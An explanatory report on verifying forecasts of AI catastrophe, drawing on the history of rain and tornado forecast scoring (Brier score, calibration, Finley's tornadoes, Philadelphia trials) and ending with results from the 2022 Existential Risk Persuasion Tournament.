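# Building verification feedback for AI risk forecasts that resolve slowly or never

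## Why forecasts of AI risk get so little feedback

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some great harm by some date, such as the death of a tenth of humanity before 2050 or human extinction before 2100. Estimates from researchers, professional forecasters and public officials can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They also reach policymakers. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recount in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

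Other fields settle disagreements like these through verification, which means systematically comparing recorded forecasts with what happened and returning the results to the forecasters. Weather forecasters became well calibrated because they made many forecasts of clearly defined events, saw the outcomes within a day and received a score for every one. Questions about AI catastrophe almost never resolve, that is, reach the point where people know the outcome and can score the forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the whole field.

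### How to score a probability

A single outcome can't show that a 30% forecast of rain was wrong, because the forecast allows for both rain and a dry day. A long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts that failed this test. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained half the time.

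Calibration alone is a low bar. A forecaster who knows the base rate, meaning how often the event happens overall, can repeat it every day, match the frequencies perfectly and never tell a wet day from a dry one. The score that Brier proposed rewards that ability as well. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier worked through ten forecasts for occasions of which three turned out wet. Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, because they told the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the printed figures are twice these.)

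The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper because someone who believes p and reports g expects a score of p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (g − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when g equals p. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper and differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes, where a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity.

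All this takes a lot of data, even for common events, because each question supplies one yes or no. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one requires many questions. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the better forecast takes a little over a hundred questions on average, which a busy forecasting website can gather quickly.

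### Six ways to get no usable answer

A question about AI risk can fail to give feedback because it resolves late, the event is very rare, nobody would be left to score the forecast, the question depends on a condition that is never met, judges cannot apply its wording, or the forecast itself changes what happens.

Delay is the most obvious problem. A forecast about 2100 will teach little to the person who makes it today. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suspect that distant feedback also makes forecasters careless, because they feel less accountable and rely more on their favourite theories. Delay can undermine honesty too, even under a proper score. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider questions that judges score as soon as the event happens, or at a deadline if it doesn't. If the question is whether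 a huge volcanic eruption will occur within twenty years, a forecaster who leaned towards yes may collect a reward next year, while one who leaned towards no has to wait the full twenty. Anyone who prefers rewards sooner will therefore give extra weight to an early eruption.

Suppose a forecaster values a payoff when the event happens w times as much as a payoff at the deadline. If they believe the event has probability p, they then get the best expected Brier score by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). At a discount rate of 3% a year, w is about 3 if the event comes 37 years before the deadline, so someone who believes 5% does best by reporting about 14%. Hoga and Lehmann analyzed data from a forecasting tournament, a contest in which many people answer the same questions and compete on accuracy, and found strong evidence that people respond to this incentive. They infer that existing forecasts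 of such events probably overstate the chance that the events happen early, though the bias may go either way where something could also rule the event out early.

Rarity is a worse problem than delay because, in practice, waiting does not solve it. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors to keep records at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 on the higher forecast and 0.999 on the lower, so each such year shifts the odds towards the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Starting from even odds, ten such years bring the odds to 1.09 to 1, and 74 years, enough to get from 2026 to 2100, bring them to just under 2 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 254 years. A single catastrophe, by contrast, would shift the odds tenfold towards the higher forecast.

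The organisers of the forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s deliberately chose questions that would resolve soon and whose probabilities they expected to fall between 10% and 90%. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that on more than 400 such questions, the winning programme's Brier scores (lower is better) were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. Its methods included identifying "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of such methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer. They add that nobody had tested how rare events must be for this to happen.

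Forecasters of rare events usually pool many questions to get enough feedback, as seismologists do. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) works with thousands of bins, each with a small probability of an earthquake, and recommends checking before any observations arrive whether the expected amount of data could show which of two forecasts is better. Its simulations use up to 20,000 bins for an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be pooled this way because the whole world is a single bin.

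When forecasts of AI catastrophe are pooled with forecasts on other topics, skill on common events can outweigh skill on rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions on events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips gets a better score of about 0.1, and so looks more skilled.

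Narayanan and Kapoor give an extreme example of this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1%. True probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the floor affects one event in a hundred, and it worsens the score on those events very little. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the flawless forecaster scores better. These numbers are so large in large part because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, the logarithmic score would usually be enough to tell them apart after about a thousand. But somebody would still have to find a thousand independent,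 resolved questions of that kind, and then show that skill on them carries over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could, since AI catastrophe is unlike anything forecasters have been right about so far.

No amount of data would help with forecasts of human extinction. A forecaster who always answers 0% gets a perfect Brier score and a perfect logarithmic score whenever people are around to do the scoring, while an honest forecaster who believes 5% and says so scores slightly worse each time. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) because forecasters can never recover from a wrong 0% under it, whereas they can under the Brier score. *The problem with the Brier score* (2004) shows that, for an event with a true chance of 10%, a forecast of 0% beats one of 25% under the Brier score. But the logarithmic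 score's infinite penalty cannot be applied if the event leaves nobody to apply it. In Hoga and Lehmann's terms, w has fallen to zero, and the best report is 0% whatever the forecaster believes.

Public attention can distort a record in the opposite direction. Hoga and Lehmann describe a known "Forecaster's Dilemma" in which people look back at forecasts mainly after a disaster, so forecasters who always predict calamity seem more accurate than skilled ones.

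Some conditional questions are never scored because their condition is never met. If someone asks how likely an AI disaster is given that governments license all large training runs, and governments never do, no forecast on that question gets a score. The questions most useful to policymakers often have this form. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to suppose that a policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged, which guarantees that the question cannot resolve. Supposing this isolates the effect of the policy, which an ordinary conditional forecast may not do. A steep carbon tax, for example, might look useless in an ordinary conditional forecast because politicians would pass one only after Florida was under water, so the worlds with the tax would mostly be ones where climate change had already done serious damage.

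Poor wording can void forecasting questions even on everyday topics. The forecasting platform Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for a system in which AI agents write the questions. Advanced AI is much harder to define than a court ruling or a share price. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A lay reader could take these for the same event. Question writers can avoid the ambiguity by choosing an exact criterion, but it may not measure what they meant to ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, where the forecast stood at 96%. The question's rules define parity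 by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy.

Finally, a warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance to an AI-assisted pandemic, governments tighten their controls, and no pandemic comes. The forecasters get a Brier score of 0.04, which is worse than the 0.0001 of a sceptic who said 1%, but nobody can tell from the scores whether the warning was a false alarm or led governments to prevent a pandemic. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, called reflexivity, among the limitations of current methods. A forecast of rapid progress can also speed up that progress by attracting investment.

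### Why ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly

Karger and colleagues concluded in 2022 that forecasting tournaments, which work by holding people to account for short-run accuracy, force a choice between rigour and relevance when the subject is existential risk. Judges can settle whether an AI model passes some test next year, but it is debatable what that result implies about extinction. Whether AI causes extinction by 2100 is clearly relevant, but the question will not resolve in time to guide anyone. There is also no objective way to pick good early-warning questions from the vast number of possible ones. Many of the probabilities are below 1%, where human judgment is unstable because people give too much weight to a tiny chance when a question draws their attention to it and otherwise ignore it.

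In their view, even a perfectly accurate tournament would leave out much of what policymakers want to know: which developments to watch, why forecasters believe what they do, and which measures would lower the risk. Ordinary accuracy scores give nobody a reason to work on these questions.

Some scholars would prefer to change the scoring rule so that it penalizes underestimating an existential risk more than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues reject this because a skewed rule would damage the credibility of the forecasts. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to add the caution afterwards. Their argument is stronger, because a skewed rule is a deliberately chosen w that every reader of the forecasts would have to work backwards to remove.

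A more basic objection is that forecasts lose accuracy so quickly as the time horizon lengthens that the effort is wasted. The 2022 paper replies that policymakers can often manage with a succession of short-range forecasts, provided they can still change course as new data come in. This is persuasive for dangers that build up visibly, but less so for those that arrive suddenly and cannot be undone. The paper was also a proposal, and it called its own estimates of the benefits guesswork.

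Since then researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing outcome. Proxy questions resolve soon and are scored in place of the long-run question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament that collected both short-run and long-run forecasts, where four months of debate barely changed the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. Yearly predictions of AI progress help check whether forecasters' understanding of the technology is keeping up with events. Conditional trees help find early questions whose answers should change a long-run forecast, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests the method on AI risk. Conditional forecasts state the risk given some event or policy, and judges can score them if that condition is met. Near misses, which nuclear regulators have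 long studied, happen more often than accidents and may show how close a system came to one. Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group. Consistency checks need no outcome, because they test whether a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability, and a related test examines how those forecasts change from one revision to the next.

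## Rain forecasts in the United States: how forecasters became calibrated

Weather services issued forecasts for decades before anyone worked out how to score them. The United States and several countries in western Europe began regular forecasting from weather charts between 1850 and 1870. The first serious argument about how to check forecasts began in 1884, over tornado forecasts.

### Finley's tornadoes

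In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes the rules. A tornado forecast counted as correct only if a funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the forecast period, which was usually eight hours. Finley relied on reports from more than 800 stations, and admitted that these were too few to cover the territory. His results for March to May were:

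| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by always forecasting "no tornado."

The forecasts were still useful, because a tornado came on 28% of the occasions when Finley predicted one and on fewer than 1% of the occasions when he didn't. Gilbert and two other critics tried to measure this skill. Gilbert calculated that 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random over the 2,803 occasions would hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes by luck. He ignored the easy correct forecasts of "no tornado" and subtracted the lucky hits both from Finley's 28 hits and from the 123 occasions with a tornado forecast, a tornado or both. This gave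 (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8), or 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce got 0.52 by taking the share of tornadoes that Finley had predicted and subtracting the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.14. On the Heidke skill score, which came into use later, Finley did 36% better than chance, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre.

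So the same four numbers give scores of 97%, 52%, 36%, 22% and 14%. When an event is rare, the choice of what to count and what to compare the forecasts with can affect the score more than the forecasts themselves do.

Doolittle's 0.14 is the fraction by which Finley could have improved on the base rate's Brier score (lower is better) by stating probabilities. Finley had to say yes or no, which amounts to stating 100% or 0%. This gave him a Brier score of 0.034, almost twice the 0.018 he would have got by quoting the base rate of 1.8% every time. If he had instead said 28% whenever he expected a tornado and 0.85% whenever he didn't, he would have scored 0.0153, which is 14% better than the base rate. Finley knew enough to beat the base rate, but he couldn't express how much he knew with a yes or a no. He could have learned the right probabilities only by checking a season of forecasts against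 what happened.

### From "a chance of rain" to a percentage

Rain is a far easier subject than tornadoes because it is much more frequent. For a long time, though, forecasters described its likelihood in words. Stallard complained in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that some forecasters used "chance" to mean 50% while others used it for less than 20%. The US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, had tried numerical probabilities as early as 1920. Brier proposed a score in 1950 that gave the Bureau a way to grade such forecasts, and the score was in general use by the early 1960s.

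Winkler and Murphy (1975) report in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that the Travelers Weather Service, a private company, began giving the public percentage forecasts of rain in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. Government forecasters started doing the same in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and extended the practice to the whole country in 1965.

Stallard and his colleagues at the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office ran a trial just before the national programme began, from February 1963 to January 1965. Four times a day the forecaster on duty wrote down a probability of rain for each 12-hour period up to two days ahead. A period counted as rainy if the gauge at Philadelphia's international airport collected a measurable amount, meaning at least a hundredth of an inch. The forecasters chose the numbers by judgment. These are the results for periods 12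 to 24 hours after the time of the weather map:

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Rainy periods | Share rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
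| Over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |

(The halves appear because Stallard divided forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighbouring rows.)

When forecasters in Brier's 1950 sample gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. In Philadelphia, it rained on 78 of 94 such occasions (83%). For forecasts up to 80%, the forecast probability and the observed frequency of rain differ by no more than three percentage points in any row of the table. Above 80%, the forecasters slightly overestimated the chance of rain.

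### How to read a record of forecasts

Meteorologists usually turn a table like this into a reliability diagram. They group the forecasts by stated probability, work out how often the event happened in each group, and plot one point per group, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Perfectly calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the event happened more often than the forecasters said. A line flatter than the diagonal means the forecasters were overconfident, with high probabilities that were too high and low ones that were too low. A steeper line means they were underconfident. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) adds a small bar chart of how often forecasters used each probability. Without it, a forecaster who almost always repeats the base rate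 can look as good as one who forecasts 10% on some days and 90% on others.

A second tool, the skill score, compares the forecasts with a simple reference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, one who matches the reference gets 0%, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The comparison is necessary because a raw Brier score depends heavily on the climate. In a desert, anyone can get a Brier score close to zero by forecasting a 1% chance of rain every day.

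The third tool explains where a score comes from. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the algebra. Sort the N forecasts into groups, and suppose that group k contains n forecasts with the stated probability f, that the event happened in a share o of them, and that the base rate across all N forecasts is b. Then:

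Brier score = sum of (n/N)(f − o)² − sum of (n/N)(o − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which is subtracted because more of it improves the score. The last term is the uncertainty from the base rate, which no forecaster can change.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 50 days and an 80% chance on another 50. It rains on 10 of the first 50 days and 35 of the second 50, so the base rate over all 100 days is 45%.

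1. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Someone who said 45% every day would get this Brier score.
2. The 20% group has no calibration error. The 80% group saw rain only 70% of the time, and it contains half the days, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005.
3. It rained 20% of the time in one group and 70% in the other. Both frequencies are 25 points from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.25² = 0.0625.

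The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19, the same as the average of the hundred squared errors. The skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.2475, or about 23%. If the forecaster had said 70% instead of 80% in the second group, the calibration error would have been zero, but the skill score would have risen only to 25%. To improve much more, the forecaster would have to get better at telling wet days from dry ones.

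Chance also affects the parts. If the days are independent, a forecaster whose 80% is exactly right will see 35 or fewer rainy days out of 50 about 6% of the time, so the calibration error in this example might be due entirely to chance. Merkle and Hartman warn that the split gives biased estimates of what a large sample would show.

Stallard used an early version of the split, with the average rain frequency of the previous 20 years as the reference. The Philadelphia forecasters' scores were 53% better than the reference for the same afternoon, 41% better for periods 12 to 24 hours ahead, 33% better for 24 to 36 hours, and only 5% better for 36 to 48 hours. Calibration hardly suffered as the range grew. Even in the last period, calibration error was 4% of the reference score, and nearly all the rest of the loss came from weak discrimination. Two days ahead, the forecasters said 70% or more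 on only 13 of 731 occasions, compared with 126 of 1,462 at the shorter range. When the maps gave little information, they could stay close to a base rate they knew well, but people who forecast AI catastrophe have no such base rate.

Some of the missing discrimination was also due to checking forecasts against a single gauge, which records only whether rain fell at one spot, while showers often wet only part of a city. For five months the Philadelphia office also checked its 12-to-24-hour forecasts against the share of ten stations between Baltimore and Newark that had rain. The improvement over the reference rose from 40% to 55%, though the office had also changed its definition of rain.

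### A skill that belonged to one event

The national programme defined the percentage as the average chance, across the points of a forecast area, that at least a hundredth of an inch of rain would fall at a point during the forecast period. Forecasters usually assumed that the chance was the same everywhere in the area, and the reading at the official gauge determined whether the event had occurred.

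Even so, many forecasters had a different event in mind. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes a 1972 questionnaire sent to forecasters across the country, which received 689 replies, a response rate of 68%. Winkler and Murphy report that only 40.1% of those who answered preferred the official definition. Another 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which is a higher number, and 14.5% preferred the share of the area they expected to get wet. About half of the forecasters also said they were influenced by how they thought the public understood the percentages. This led some to push their numbers towards a plain yes or no and others to keep close to the base rate, neither of which a proper scoring rule rewards.

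An experiment in St Louis tested how far the forecasters' calibration extended. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters produced 771 sets of forecasts. Each set contained the average chance of rain at a point in the metropolitan area, the chance of rain at each of five specific gauges, the expected share of the area that would get rain, and the chance of rain at at least one of 20 gauges. Winkler and Murphy found that the first three kinds of forecast were well calibrated and agreed with one another, but that the fourth was too low, since rain fell on at least one gauge considerably more often than the forecasters said it would.

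Rain at any one gauge is also rain in the area, so the chance of rain in the area can't be lower than the chance at any gauge within it. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, found that forecasters in St Louis broke this rule 7.7% of the time. In another 89% of cases, the forecasters gave the area the same chance as the highest they gave any gauge, which is right only if rain anywhere in the area is certain to reach that gauge. They made these errors even though the definitions were printed on the answer sheets. They had practised forecasting rain at a gauge for years, but did badly at forecasting rain in the surrounding area on the same days with the same maps. This matters for any attempt to judge long-run forecasts by short-run accuracy, because a question about an AI benchmark result differs far more from one about human extinction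 than these two rain questions differ from each other.

In a second experiment, by contrast, calibration did carry over to a new kind of question. Four forecasters in Denver, with an average of 26 years in the job and almost six years of giving probabilities, stated ranges for the next high or low temperature, which they had not done before. Two of them chose ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the temperature. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, judged these ranges very reliable. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges 73% of the time.

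The other two had to use ranges exactly 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide and say how likely each was to contain the temperature. They were overconfident. Over 122 forecasts, they gave the narrower range an average chance of 60% and the wider one 80%, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time. Different people used each method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people. It does show that experienced forecasters can be well calibrated in one format and overconfident in another when forecasting the same quantity.

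In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American operational and experimental programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

### Did feedback cause the calibration?

American rain forecasters saw the outcome within a day or two and worked in a service that scored their forecasts. At least some of them also received the results. Murphy and Winkler cite a 1967 Weather Bureau memorandum on using a regional office's "verification printout" to improve rain probabilities. The American record alone can't establish that this feedback made the forecasters calibrated, though that is a natural explanation.

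The Philadelphia forecasters, for example, were already well calibrated during the first two years in which their office recorded probabilities. They had some feedback from years of seeing what weather followed their forecasts, but they did not need a long history of scored percentages. In earlier classroom trials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, even inexperienced forecasters showed some skill, except on events that happen very rarely or nearly always.

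Murphy and Winkler's questionnaire asked forecasters what information they received about the accuracy and reliability of their own and their colleagues' forecasts, and how that information affected them. Such answers can show what forecasters think has helped them, which may differ from what actually helped. In their paper on the St Louis, Denver and guidance experiments, Murphy and Winkler still listed the use of feedback among the subjects that needed experimental study.

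Murphy later tested the effect of feedback with the meteorologist Harald Daan in a forecasting experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) compares the first year of the experiment with the second, after the forecasters had received feedback on their calibration. The forecasts were better in the second year. This is the most direct evidence from working forecasters, but every forecaster received feedback, so the improvement could also have come from the extra year of practice or the different weather.

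A laboratory gives researchers more control. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them feedback before each of the last three. Some learned only the outcomes, while others learned their scores for calibration or other aspects of performance. Calibration feedback made people better calibrated and corrected their habit of stating probabilities that were too high.

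It makes sense that a summary would teach forecasters more than a series of outcomes, since one rainy day can't show that a 20% forecast was wrong. A forecaster who learns that it rained on 40 of the 100 days when they gave a 20% chance of rain knows what to change. Researchers who study other kinds of forecasting have often found that outcomes alone help least, because people can't separate their own errors from luck.

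In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked bridge players to estimate the chance that a contract would succeed, and found that experts were well calibrated while amateurs were overconfident. Keren's explanation was that feedback improves calibration when the items are alike, as bridge hands are, and does little when every question is about something new. A forecaster who learns that their 70% forecasts of rain were too high can say 60% the next time the weather map looks the same, but it is much less clear what they should change if their 70% forecasts were too high across a mixture of elections, epidemics and share prices.

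Merkle and Hartman point out that Murphy's split assumes every forecast concerns the same kind of event, which makes it hard to apply to mixed questions. A tournament run for US intelligence agencies, for example, included questions on regime change, the Eurozone crisis and the spread of disease. An analyst can calculate how often the first-listed answer was correct, but this "base rate" depends on the arbitrary order of the answers. Merkle and Hartman therefore average over many ways of grouping the answers, which makes it possible to compare forecasters, although the questions still concern different kinds of events.

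The main alternative explanation for the forecasters' calibration is that they relied on statistical guidance. By the early 1970s, a government system called PEATMOS gave them a ready-made probability of rain by combining a physical model of the atmosphere with statistics on how often rain had followed each kind of model output. If forecasters had copied that probability, their calibration would show little about human learning.

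Murphy and Winkler tested this in the winter of 1972–73 with nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle. Each forecaster studied everything except the guidance and wrote down a probability, then looked at the guidance and wrote down another. The second forecasts scored almost the same as the first. The guidance alone scored slightly better than the forecasters at Great Falls and slightly worse than those in Seattle. The Seattle forecasters seem to have given it little attention, since their average chance of rain was 35% both before and after they saw it, while the guidance averaged 43%.

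Murphy and Winkler caution that showing the guidance last probably understated its effect. The forecasters may also have learned from earlier guidance before the experiment started. But earlier guidance can't easily explain the Philadelphia results, because those forecasters worked before PEATMOS existed, when Stallard expected the cost of computers to limit their use in local studies for years. Guidance therefore can't have been necessary for good calibration one day ahead. It may matter more today. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) reports that the National Weather Service, formerly the Bureau, was by then producing statistical probabilities for many kinds of weather.

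Most likely, the forecasters' knowledge of the weather gave them their discrimination, and feedback on many similar cases helped them assign the right probabilities. The St Louis results fit this explanation well. The Denver results suggest that expertise can also help forecasters assign the right probabilities, and Murphy and Winkler credited expertise for the fact that even their overconfident pair did better than the non-experts in other studies.

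### When the climate moves

The same institutions also make seasonal forecasts and record them as probabilities, but these forecasts are much harder to get right. At the end of 1994, the US Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, began issuing maps every month for periods up to a year ahead. The maps gave the chance that a season would be unusually warm, unusually cool or near normal in each of 102 areas of the country, and did the same for rain and snow. The Center defined the categories so that each had occurred one third of the time between 1961 and 1990.

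Wilks checked the forecasts against the weather of 1995 to 1998 and found them too cool and too dry at every lead time. At the shortest lead time, the forecasters gave unusually warm seasons an average chance of 35%, close to the historical rate of one third, but such seasons occurred about 49% of the time. The country had become warmer and wetter than in the reference period, and the forecasters had not allowed for the change.

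The forecasters could still tell one season from another, since warm seasons were more common when they forecast a higher chance of one. They would have been right to raise the chance further than they did. Murphy's split separates this ability, called discrimination, from the error in the average. For warm seasons at the shortest range, discrimination improved the Brier score by 0.012, while the error in the average worsened it by 0.138², or 0.019. Someone who knew in advance how often warm seasons would come in those four years, and gave that one number for every forecast, would have scored better than the forecasters.

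Wilks compares users of these forecasts to a gambler who believes that two dice are fair when one of them has two sixes and no three. The average throw is 7.5, but the gambler expects 7. Once somebody has checked enough throws, they can easily correct the forecasts by moving them all by the average error and stretching or shrinking them around the new average. But the correction works only if the future resembles the years used to calculate it, so the gambler would have to start over if someone replaced the die again.

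The seasonal record also contains fewer independent forecasts than its size suggests. Each month's maps contained 2,856 probabilities for the low categories alone, but neighbouring areas tend to have the same weather, and a map of the whole country typically had three or fewer major features. The three-month seasons also overlapped, so four years provide only 16 separate seasons. Much of the forecasters' skill seems to have come from one phenomenon, the warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific known as El Niño and La Niña. Forecasters get very little feedback from such a record before conditions change. This problem is worse for AI forecasters, because the technology may work quite differently two years after they make a forecast.

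### Making more past

Meteorologists can get years of feedback without waiting for it. In a reforecast, they run the current version of a computer model on weather observations from a past date to predict the weather that followed. Running the model from 1 March in each of the last twenty years, for example, gives twenty forecasts whose outcomes are already known. If the model is two degrees too cold on average, forecasters can correct for this in today's forecast.

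One study used reforecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to correct forecasts, made weeks ahead, of seven large-scale weather patterns over the Atlantic and Europe (abstract reposted on a weather forum by sebastiaan, 2021, in *Studie naar kwaliteit van verwachtingen in seizoenen*). The corrections improved the forecasts most in summer, when the model's biases were large, and hardly helped in winter. Yet forecasts were useful about five days further ahead in winter than in summer. As in Murphy's split, removing a bias is different from knowing more about what will happen.

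Reforecasting works because the weather model gets only the observations from the starting date. A person forecasting the weather of March 1993 may remember the storm, and a person forecasting the AI progress of 2022 will remember ChatGPT. Researchers who test AI forecasters on past events must also make sure the training data doesn't reveal the answers. Reforecasts cannot provide examples of an event that has never happened.

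### Conditions to look for in other fields

Six features of rain forecasting made verification possible and useful, and they provide a standard for attempts to get feedback on AI risk:

1. The event has a definition that leaves little to argue about afterwards, such as a hundredth of an inch in a named gauge, and the forecasters have that same event in mind.
2. There are many similar cases, and they are independent enough that a thousand forecasts do not amount to a handful.
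3. The outcome arrives quickly, before the thing being forecast has changed.
4. Forecasters record a probability in advance, instead of a yes, a no or a phrase like "a slight chance".
5. A simple reference forecast, such as the base rate, shows how much of a good score anyone could have had for nothing.
6. The results go back to the people who made the forecasts, grouped so that they can see which of their numbers were too high or too low.

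## The 2022 existential risk tournament: does short-run accuracy show whose long-run forecasts to trust?

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, but the people who make them can also forecast next year's events. If those who are more accurate about next year tend to share a view about 2100, that might be a reason to trust the view. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected both kinds of forecast from the same people.

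The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, typically people who worked on the risks in question at universities, research labs or think tanks. They forecast near-term outcomes, such as AI test results and the cost of hydrogen, as well as catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants moved over four stages from forecasting alone to debating online, first in separate groups of superforecasters and experts and then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. It also gave prizes for good explanations.

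These are the median forecasts for AI, from a summary that Hadshar wrote with FRI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

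The experts' forecast for extinction by 2100, using the tournament's definition in the bottom half of the table, is about eight times the superforecasters'. FRI had expected the four months of debate to close this gap, according to a post on its research plans by Morris and the institute, but the gap hardly narrowed.

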